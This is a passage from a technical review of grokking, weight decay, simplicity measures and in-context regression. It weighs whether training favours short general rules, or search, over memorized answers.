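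For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorizes the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies doesn't affect its performance on them. The circuit forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Removing the frequencies now hurts performance on the training pairs more and more, so the network is already using the general rule on pairs it had memorized. Its parameters shrink throughout this period, but its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes. That accuracy jumps during a cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, as weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers. Until then, these remnants add noise to the logits that overwhelms the rule's output on unseen pairs.

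So the sudden jump follows a gradual change. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive measures of this change from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They therefore can't use these measures to predict a jump in a network whose final mechanism they don't yet know.

### Why the general circuit wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why a network would change its method after reaching perfect training accuracy. Some loss remains at that point, and training can reduce it by raising the logit of the right answer further above the rest. Larger parameters produce larger logits, but weight decay penalizes large parameters. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces the largest logits for a given parameter norm (the square root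 of the sum of the squared parameters). Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency, and their account measures simplicity by it rather than by a count of bits.

Suppose a memorizing circuit and a general one produce equally large logits on $D$ training examples. They then fit the data equally well, and their total losses differ only in the penalty. If $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay and $P$ a circuit's norm, the difference is

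$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(P_{\text{mem}}(D)^2 - P_{\text{gen}}^2\right).$$

The general circuit already gives the right answer to any example that joins the training set, so $P_{\text{gen}}$ doesn't depend on $D$. The memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new example, so $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ grows. With a handful of examples, memorizing should be cheaper. The two costs are equal at a critical dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$, where

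$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}.$$

If, for illustration, each stored example added 1 to the squared norm and the general circuit had a squared norm of 1,500, the critical size would be 1,500 examples. Since $\alpha$ multiplies the whole bracket, stronger weight decay increases the effect of the difference in squared norm but doesn't change the critical size. The handover inequality in the argument for search has the same form, with bits in place of norm.

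Varma and colleagues tested separately how the parameter norm of each circuit changes with the amount of training data. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. To get networks that used only the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric method. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the amount of data, while the norm of the general networks stayed flat.

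The general circuit must also be slower to learn, or test performance would not lag behind training performance. In a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, Varma and colleagues varied speed and efficiency independently. When both tables could grow equally fast, test performance improved along with training performance. If the general table was less efficient, it never replaced the memorizing one.

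### Running the change backwards

This account implies that if a network has already found the general rule, and training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, the network should go back to memorizing, which is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking and tested it. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset. The networks already answered every pair in the subset correctly, but when the subset was small enough, their accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The drop came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested, as the equation requires.

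Removing examples can do harm, which would not happen if a network kept the general rule once it had found it. This is the best evidence from modular addition that efficiency determines which of the two circuits the network uses.

Near the critical size the two circuits should be evenly matched, so a network might settle on a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with only partial accuracy on unseen pairs after a delayed rise. Many more stayed at partial accuracy for a time. In one run with 1,532 pairs, which they chose as an example, accuracy rose to 55% and stayed there for ten million epochs. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy went to 100%. They suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

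The critical size is less clear-cut than the derivation suggests. Networks that had ungrokked reached about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept "oversimplified" because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### How long the change takes

Several groups have since tried to predict the length of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, start from the shrinking itself. At each step, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ with step size $\eta$ multiplies every parameter by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the squared norm $V$ falls by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$. If generalization arrives when $V$ has fallen from its value at memorization, $V_{\text{mem}}$, to some threshold $V_\star$, the delay is

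$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ corrects for the optimizer used, AdamW, which shrinks the weights of one-layer transformers only about a quarter as fast as plain gradient descent would ($\kappa \approx 0.24$). With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 1$ and a tenfold fall in the squared norm, the delay is about 4,800 steps, or about 48,000 with a tenth of the weight decay.

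Truong and colleagues fitted the constants on one set-up and predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 18%. In six runs, they either froze the norm or switched off weight decay as soon as the network had memorized the training data. None of the six generalized, while all three untouched runs did. Shrinking the norm isn't enough on its own, because the parameter vector also had to turn nearly 48° before the network generalized. In the six blocked runs it turned only about 12°.

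Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, took a more empirical route and trained small networks of another type, with two hidden layers and no attention, in 384 configurations. In the 297 runs that generalized after memorizing, the number of steps until generalization roughly followed

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto \frac{1}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\eta^{0.50}\,H^{0.27}},$$

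where $H$ is the width of the network and $D$ the share of all pairs in the training set. Doubling the data makes generalization come about four times sooner. Doubling weight decay makes it come 1.6 times sooner, and doubling the width only 1.2 times.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the exponents. The formula is based on three widths and accounts for 73% of the variation. It also gives a finite wait for any amount of data, however small, which can't be right if there is a critical dataset size. By the formula, going from 30% of the data to 29% should add about 7% to the wait, but Power and colleagues saw increases of 40–50% in that range, on a different task and with transformers. The exponents of 0.50 and 0.64 also disagree with the formula of Truong and colleagues, in which the delay is inversely proportional to both $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

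Width may matter more in small models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with ten primes. The models began to grok consistently at about the size where memorizing took as long as generalizing.

Kataria also conjectures a sharp threshold near $\lambda = 1$, below which networks keep their memorized answers. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, puts the threshold at 0.016 for small transformers. The type of network explains little of the gap, since Verma measured a threshold of just 0.051 for a network without attention. Such figures also don't carry over between optimizers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best setting for a transformer was 5,000 times the best setting for a simpler network with a different optimizer. The measured threshold also depends on how long the networks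 are trained. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning addition and multiplication together needed about 13,000 steps to generalize on addition at $\lambda = 1$ and 98,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$, so an experiment that stopped at 50,000 steps would have found a threshold between those two values.

Too much weight decay also hurts generalization. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a 12,000-parameter network to add modulo 10. The network generalized in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with weight decay of 0.1, and in none with weight decay of 1.0.

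### How weight decay changes what a network represents

Varma and colleagues explain which circuit a network ends up using, but not how the network learns new features once it gets every training example right. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for networks trained on squared error, the squared distance between output and target.

Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs back, so they never quite reach their targets, even when every answer is correct. How far they fall short depends on the pattern in the data. Let $\Lambda$ measure how strongly small changes to the parameters can move the output along a given pattern. In a network with one hidden layer, the share of that pattern which stays unlearned after the first fit is

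$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda},$$

with $\lambda$ rescaled to suit the loss. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a pattern with $\Lambda = 1$ is 2% short, and one with $\Lambda = 0.02$ is 50% short. The waves that modular addition requires start out among the weakly represented patterns. Their remaining error keeps driving the network to strengthen them, while weight decay wears them down. If the error wins, the waves grow smoothly. Accuracy on unseen pairs still jumps, because many of those pairs cross from wrong to right at about the same strength.

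The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, as Truong and colleagues also found. It also predicts that as weight decay increases, the network first fails to generalize and then fails to fit even its training data. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in a grid of 7,560 networks, and a similar one in a smaller grid of transformers, to which the derivation does not strictly apply.

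The timing proves little by itself because, as Pracher and colleagues note, linear models can show the same dependence on $\eta\lambda$ even though their features never change. Their better evidence is that the wave patterns kept developing inside the networks after training accuracy had levelled off. The derivation also follows only one wave at a time and assumes without proof that the leftover error strengthens that wave.

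If the mechanism is right, weight decay penalizes the memorized solution more heavily and also keeps the error from disappearing, so the network can still learn the general solution from it.

### Generalizing without weight decay

The division run of 2022 is still hard for all of these accounts to explain. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularization, meaning any measure that discourages a network from merely fitting its training data. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also worked for them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that none of five networks without weight decay generalized on addition modulo 31, while every network with weight decay that fitted its training data did. But the 12,000-parameter network sometimes generalized without weight decay, and so did Power and colleagues' network.

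Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself mildly prefers efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) describes one candidate mechanism. Without weight decay, the norm of the last layer can grow until training becomes unstable and abruptly moves the parameters to a different region, and accuracy on unseen data often improves at the same time. The survey also describes an experiment in which networks grokked while a reversed penalty increased their norm, which is hard to explain by norm alone.

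*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives a different explanation. A network that has memorized its data can reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing any of its answers. Eventually the logits grow so large that rounding erases the remaining error, and learning stops. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors it causes. In the paper, removing the scaling part from each training step produces generalization without weight decay or the usual delay.

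If networks find the general rule once nothing blocks their learning, an explicit penalty on norm isn't what leads them to it, though a bias built into gradient descent could still favor it. The ungrokking result is harder to explain as a rounding problem, because there the network loses a rule it has already learned. Rounding problems and the norm penalty probably both affect which solution a network ends up with.

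Weight decay may also help a network keep the rule. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay generalized late and then lost the ability, while an otherwise identical network with a small amount of weight decay kept it. However, when Verma followed 20 networks with weight decay for 20,000 epochs, four of them lost the rule.

### A formula with nothing to compare

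The general circuit uses the same fixed formula for every sum. It computes the angle of the sum, and the last layer then translates that angle into a number by scoring all 113 possible answers and taking the highest. No step proposes an answer, tests it and moves on to another. The scoring could pass for search, with the answers as candidates and the cosine as the criterion, but these networks give every answer this way, even when they have only memorized their training pairs.

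This case counts against the view that heuristics dominate, which implied a patchwork of rules for different sums. Each frequency is unreliable alone, but it applies to every sum, and all the generalizing networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay used some version of the same method. Both of the other views predicted a single general method. The case doesn't distinguish between them, because modular addition has a short direct formula that fits in one layer, and a network would gain nothing by searching. It does support the claim that training can favour a simpler general solution, at least when simplicity is measured by parameter norm. Whether the same networks can also be described in fewer bits would have to be measured separately.

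Even that support depends on the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized at once when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, and after a delay when trained on 30–50%. With 10% or 20%, they memorized the training pairs but did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has fewer pairs to memorize, the networks learned the general rule with a weight decay of 5 but never with the usual 1.

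## Which kind of simplicity training favours

The modular addition experiments are evidence that training favours small parameters. But the argument for search depends on training favouring short descriptions, and Vendrov pointed out that these two preferences can differ. Researchers also use "simple" to mean compressing to a small file, taking up a large share of parameter space, or running quickly.

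### Five measures of simplicity

Whether the puzzle game's search program, with its 2,000 bits and 50 steps, counts as simple depends on the measure.

| Measure | What it counts | Is a short search program simple? |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Bits in the shortest program that does the job | Yes, however long it runs |
| Parameter norm | The overall size of the parameters | Probably, in a network that reuses one block of layers. In an ordinary network, every repetition of the search step adds to the norm |
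| Compressed size of the weights | Bits in the smallest file that restores the network almost unchanged | Yes, if the network stores the search step once. Less so if each layer has its own copy |
| Share of parameter space | The fraction of parameter settings that produce a given behaviour | Unknown |
| Running time | Steps or operations per answer | No |

Theorists call program length in this sense Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, and it depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this dependence because a program written in one language can run in any other with an interpreter, which adds only a constant number of bits. Carlsmith finds it unclear when such constants matter. In the puzzle game, the search program and the 200 heuristics differed in length by only 6,000 bits. An interpreter can easily be longer than that, so a different language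 could change which of the two is shorter.

Carlsmith often prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for it. Parameters saved on one task can be used for another, which is a reason to expect training to favour algorithms that need fewer.

### Small parameters and short programs

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the smaller of two weights has the longer description. A weight of 0.1 is the fraction 1/10, which has a short code. Weight decay favours a weight of 0.02234 because it is smaller, although its fraction, 1117/50,000, has a longer code.

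One experiment compared description length with a penalty on squared weights, using small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in strings such as matched parentheses. Each run started from a network that already solved the task exactly. A genetic algorithm then made random changes and kept the networks with the best scores. When the score included the network's description length, the exact solution for parentheses survived, at 113 bits. When the score included the penalty on squared weights instead, the run ended with a 1,140-bit network whose loss on test strings was 10.7% above the lowest possible.

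Two details weaken this result. The 113-bit network came from an earlier search for short descriptions, so it was likely to do well by that standard. And when the algorithm could change the weights but not the wiring, as in ordinary training, the penalty on squared weights produced a 408-bit network with a loss only 1.2% too high. Still, gradient descent with a norm penalty also moved away from the exact solutions on all three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could test it.

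Gradient descent can't minimize description length directly, because description length changes in jumps and has no gradient. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that transformers have training objectives that would give nearly optimal compression as resources grow, but these objectives may be hard to optimize.

Norm and program length do line up in one kind of network. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped networks, recurrent ones that can run for as long as they need, with parameters stored at a fixed precision $\delta$. For a function $f$ whose shortest program has length $K(f)$, the smallest norm of any such network that computes it satisfies

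$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $K(f)$ grows. With $p = 2$, the left side is the squared norm that weight decay penalizes. If the formula held exactly for programs as short as those in the puzzle game, the 2,000-bit search program would need about 180 nonzero parameters of size $\delta$. The 8,000 bits of heuristics would need about 620, and 100,000 bits of memorized solutions about 6,000.

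This is the best theoretical support for the argument that compression favours search, but it concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Musat also asks whether random small weights favour short programs in looped networks, and gets a partial negative result. As the networks get wider, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost every network runs forever without giving an answer.

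The corresponding theory for ordinary networks is less favourable to search. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates a weighted sum of parameter sizes to circuit size, the number of elementary operations in a circuit. A circuit needs separate parts for every step, so 50 rounds of search take up 50 times the space of one. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs on tasks where the running time is much greater than the description length, and search is clearly such a task.

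By this measure a long computation is complex, so the compute objection is partly an objection about simplicity. But the guarantee is loose, because minimizing the sum might produce a circuit of a million operations where a thousand would do. The sum also weights each parameter by its effect on the output, which ordinary weight decay does not.

### Counting bits for modular addition

The minimum description length principle compares models by the length of a two-part message. Suppose a sender has to transmit the answers to a set of sums, and the receiver already has the questions. The sender first describes a model $M$, then whatever the model fails to explain about the data $D$. The best model makes the total shortest:

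$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

The training set in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment contained about 3,830 sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so specifying it takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits. The figures for the two rules below are invented.

| Message | Model (bits) | Data left over (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, with no model | 0 | 26,100 | 26,100 |
| Lookup table | 26,100 | 0 | 26,100 |
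| Rule that is right 90% of the time | 500 | 4,400 | 4,900 |
| Exact rule | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

A lookup table saves nothing, because it only moves the answers from one part of the message to the other. The partial rule gets 383 sums wrong, and the sender needs about 1,800 bits to identify them and 2,600 to correct them.

The order depends on the amount of data. With fewer than about 90 sums, memorizing gives the shortest message. Between 90 and 1,300, the partial rule does, and beyond that the exact rule does. Pressure towards short descriptions can therefore favour heuristics for some time before it favours a general method.

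The exact rule could be much shorter than 2,000 bits. In Python it is `(a+b)%113`, nine characters or 72 bits, which would beat memorization after 11 examples. The networks that Varma and colleagues trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples. If training were minimizing bits, the trigonometric circuit would therefore take around 13,600 bits. We shouldn't take this figure literally, since they explain the switch from memorization by norm. But the rule is unsurprisingly more complex for a network, which has to build the remainder operation from sines and cosines, while Python has it built in.

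### Complexity during grokking

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 and estimated each network's complexity by the size in bits of its compressed weights.

Compressing the weights directly reveals almost nothing, because random detail left over from their starting values and from training keeps the file about the same size throughout training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove detail first, by rounding the weights to a coarse grid and, where it helps, replacing a weight matrix with an approximation built from fewer components. If the training loss changes by less than a set tolerance, they compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. An automated search tries different amounts of rounding and approximation and keeps the smallest file. The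 resulting files are 30–40 times smaller than those from direct compression.

DeMoss and colleagues found that networks' complexity rose as they memorized their training data and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the networks never generalized and stayed complex. The rise and fall appeared at every tolerance the researchers tried.

So the general rule for modular addition is simpler in bits as well as in norm. Measuring bits is useful because norm can be a poor measure of simplicity. DeMoss and colleagues point out that a network whose weights are all 10 is no harder to describe than one whose weights are all 1. A network can also store information in the later digits of small weights, as happened in some of these experiments.

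However, DeMoss and colleagues got their main results from networks trained with more than weight decay. They also added noise to the weights and applied a penalty to matrices with many components. Their compression removes the same kinds of detail, so some of the fall may come from the penalty. When the compression used only rounding, networks trained with weight decay alone did not show the pattern for addition and subtraction. The compressed networks were also too large for the standard mathematical guarantees of generalization, which for addition would require a file of roughly 5,000 bits at most.

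Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a similar fall in complexity with a different measure. They sorted each layer's weights into four equally full bins, so that shrinking all the weights together would not change the result. They divided the binned weights into 4×4 blocks and scored each block by how often small random programs produce its pattern. In a 48-layer transformer, complexity stayed high until about step 1,000 and dropped sharply over the next 9,000 steps, when the network began to generalize. The finished network barely used the attention heads in its middle 16 layers, so the extra layers did not result in a longer computation.

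### The local learning coefficient

Another way to measure a solution's complexity is by how precisely a network's parameters have to be set. Take all the settings near a trained network whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of its own, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they occupy. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter:

$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

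Here $c$ is a constant, and $m$, the multiplicity, sets the size of a smaller correction. In a network with two parameters that both matter, $\lambda$ is 1, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of 100. If one parameter has no effect, $\lambda$ is ½ and the volume shrinks only by a factor of 10. A low $\lambda$ means many parameter settings work about equally well, so a few digits per parameter are enough to describe the solution.

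Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this coefficient to the two-part message. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture and give shorter codes to solutions that fill more of its parameter space. A solution that fills 1/1,024 of the space gets a 10-bit code. Suppose the network can represent the true source of the data exactly. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for $n$ examples, some two-part code exceeds the ideal message length by only

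$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. They call this a singular version of the principle, because it covers models in which different parameter settings can behave identically. Each doubling of the data adds about $\lambda$ bits. The classical theory assumes that every parameter matters and gives $d/2$ bits for a network with $d$ parameters, which can be far more.

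Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large language model. To estimate it, researchers let the parameters wander at random near their trained values $w^*$, with a preference for low loss, and measure how far the average loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

$L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ sets how strong the preference is.

Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with actual compression in open Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every parameter to one of a fixed number of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, and a linear fit explained at least 98% of the variation.

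The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even without a direct connection. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per parameter, but the plot shows a different quantity, whose logarithm is the number of bits. The relation was looser when the researchers compressed the models by approximating their weight matrices. The estimates also depend on settings such as $\beta$ that theory doesn't yet determine.

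The direction in which complexity changes during training is more informative. Language models became more complex as they trained, whereas the networks in the grokking experiments became simpler after memorizing. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also found rising complexity in a language model, using a different estimate of volume. The two-part message allows for both, because a more complex model shortens the total message if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. A language model still has many patterns to learn, whereas a network trained on modular addition can replace its memorized answers with a single rule.

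### Random networks and simple functions

Scherlis and Belrose favour what they call the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize because simple solutions occupy a larger share of parameter space. This is much like johnswentworth's explanation of compact policies. If the hypothesis is right, a network with random parameters should already tend to compute something simple.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2023) tested this on functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions. The researchers drew random parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times and scored the resulting functions with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low scores to repetitive strings.

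Valle-Pérez and colleagues had earlier found that the probability of a function $f$ falls off roughly exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Complex functions are far more numerous, and their number roughly doubles with each extra bit. In an ordinary network the two effects nearly cancel, so random parameters are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. A function picked at random from the whole set would almost certainly be complex.

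To find out whether this bias helps networks generalize, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by switching the activation function to tanh and using large random starting weights, which make complex functions more likely. They then trained the original and modified networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chooses among them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The strongly biased network generalized well when the target was simple, and the weakly biased one did much worse. Both failed on very complex targets.

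This is good evidence that a bias in the architecture helps networks generalize. Gradient descent added little to that bias in this experiment, since training produced much the same functions as random sampling would.

The simplicity bias depends on a network's architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces it to common components, including ReLU activations (which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero), residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and layer normalization (which rescales activations). Transformers with random weights are also biased towards simple sequences, but some architectures have a weaker bias or none.

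In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which simplicity bias does harm. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs, and they used an outer training loop to design the activation function. On image classification, the learned functions looked much like existing ones and helped little. On 16 tabular datasets, they produced more complex networks that closed the gap with decision trees, an older method that usually does better on such data.

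The bias can also lead a network to the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. The ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with a new activation function relied more on the photograph.

On addition modulo 27, the designed function resembled a sine wave. Networks using it learned about ten times faster and hardly grokked, although some later lost accuracy. This shows how much the simplicity of a rule depends on the network learning it. A very short program can compute modular addition, but the answers repeat periodically. ReLU networks are poorly suited to representing that pattern, while networks with a wave-like function built in learn it easily.

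### From simple solutions to search

None of these experiments measured the length of a search program or compared search with heuristics. Several could not have done so, because they score only a network's outputs. On loop-free mazes, for example, dead-end filling and shortest-path search compute the same function and so have the same Lempel–Ziv score. A bias towards simple functions therefore cannot favour one over the other.

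If anything, a bias towards outputs that change only gradually as the input changes works against solving mazes by any method, because changing two passages, as between Mazes A and B, can change the best route.

Norm, compressed size and the local learning coefficient depend on the parameters themselves, so they could distinguish a network that solves mazes by searching from one that fills dead ends. So far, researchers have used these measures to compare memorized answers with a general rule, or one stage of training with another. A direct test would compare the complexity of two networks known to use the different methods, with the same architecture and equal accuracy on the same mazes. It would have to include several implementations of search, because a single poor one could make search in general look complex.

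Even then, the result would hold only for that architecture, because simplicity bias can only favour methods the network can run. Accuracy also affects which method is favoured. In the two-part message, the length needed to describe a more complex model grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, while the length needed to encode its errors grows in proportion to that number. With enough data, a complex method that makes fewer mistakes therefore gives a shorter total message than a simple one, whether or not it searches.

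## Regression in context: from remembered tasks to a general learning procedure

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations will often translate a fourth. Linear regression is a version of this simple enough to analyze exactly. A transformer is given input-output pairs from a hidden linear function and must predict the output for one more input. It can recognize the function as one from its training, or it can fit a function to the examples from scratch. Fitting is optimization, at least in the sense that the answer minimizes an error, so regression is the closest experimental test of whether the move from memorization to generalization can produce an optimizer inside a network.

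### Two ways to predict the next output

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) define a task as a list of eight numbers, $w$. Each input $x$ is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is $w \cdot x$ plus noise. Before training, they draw $M$ tasks at random from a normal distribution and fix them. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks with up to 16 new random inputs. Since the inputs are always new, the network can't store answers, so "memorization" here means storing the $M$ tasks.

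The best possible predictor for the training data has the list of tasks. It checks how badly each one fits the examples so far and takes an average that strongly favours those that fit well:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression doesn't use the list. It is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients:

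$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the example inputs and $y$ their outputs. If every sequence came with a brand-new task, no predictor could do better than this.

The memorizing predictor does better than ridge regression on tasks from training and worse on most others. Suppose each task is a single slope, training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. If the hidden slope is 2.4 and the examples are (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8), the memorizing predictor gives slope 3 about nine million times the weight of slope 1, so it estimates 3.00. Ridge regression estimates 12/5.25 = 2.29, which is much closer. If the hidden slope is 3 and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the memorizing predictor estimates 3.00 and ridge regression only 2.86.

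### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on different numbers of tasks. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, the networks' predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

The researchers then trained the networks on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra data made the networks less like ridge regression when there were up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, and more like it when there were $2^{15}$ or more. The second result is surprising because the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss than ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, so the networks settled on a method that was not the best for their training objective.

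The networks may do well on new tasks because they can't store so many tasks precisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorizing predictor by spreading each stored task into a cloud, choosing the spread that worked best on new tasks. The networks still did better than the blurred predictor, so imprecise storage doesn't fully explain their success.

The threshold rose from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks as the number of dimensions went from 8 to 32, which is slow given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made performance worse. A four-layer network had a threshold of only $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks, and making this small network deeper or wider raised it, so more capacity favoured memorization up to a point.

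### The general solution can come first

Transformers learning regression in context can generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of grokking. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on between one and 32,768 tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks showed what the paper calls "transient ridge": their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialized in their training tasks. With only a few tasks, the networks memorized them without first approaching ridge regression. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

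The order differs because the two solutions no longer fit the data equally well. In modular addition, the memorized answers and the general rule were both right on every training example, so the simpler one could take over at no cost in accuracy. In regression, the memorizing solution always fits the training data better, and ridge regression is simpler only when the list of tasks is long. Carroll and colleagues measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, and borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ examples, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the smallest

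$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss.

As an invented example, suppose memorizing has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a coefficient 100 higher. Ridge regression is then favoured until about 117,000 examples, and memorizing after that. If more tasks shrink the loss difference to 0.001, the switch comes at about 1.4 million examples.

A bias towards simplicity can therefore explain why a general procedure appears, but it does not ensure that the procedure lasts. Further training on the same tasks gives fit more weight relative to simplicity and can remove an ability the network already had. The argument that compression favours search has the same weakness. Even if search were the simplest good policy, a network trained long enough on a limited set of situations could replace it with a more complex policy that fits those situations better.

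Carroll and colleagues found partial support for their explanation. The estimated coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which suggests that those networks had memorized their tasks only approximately. The theory also predicts that ridge regression must always be replaced eventually, but above the threshold it never was. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the networks above the threshold lacked capacity, needed longer training or followed a different rule.

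The two methods may also help each other as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a classification task on which in-context learning also appears and then fades. It reports that the network's final strategy combines stored labels with information from the context, and that competing strategies can help each other form.

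### Predicting the switch from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They treat each output as a blend of the memorizing and the general prediction. After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\eta(N,M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right).$$

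$\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss. Each $K$ is a predictor's complexity in bits, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data the predictor needs. Only the first term grows with training. If each of a task's eight numbers takes 16 bits, storing 64 tasks takes 8,192 bits and storing 32,768 tasks takes 4.2 million, while the code for ridge regression stays the same length.

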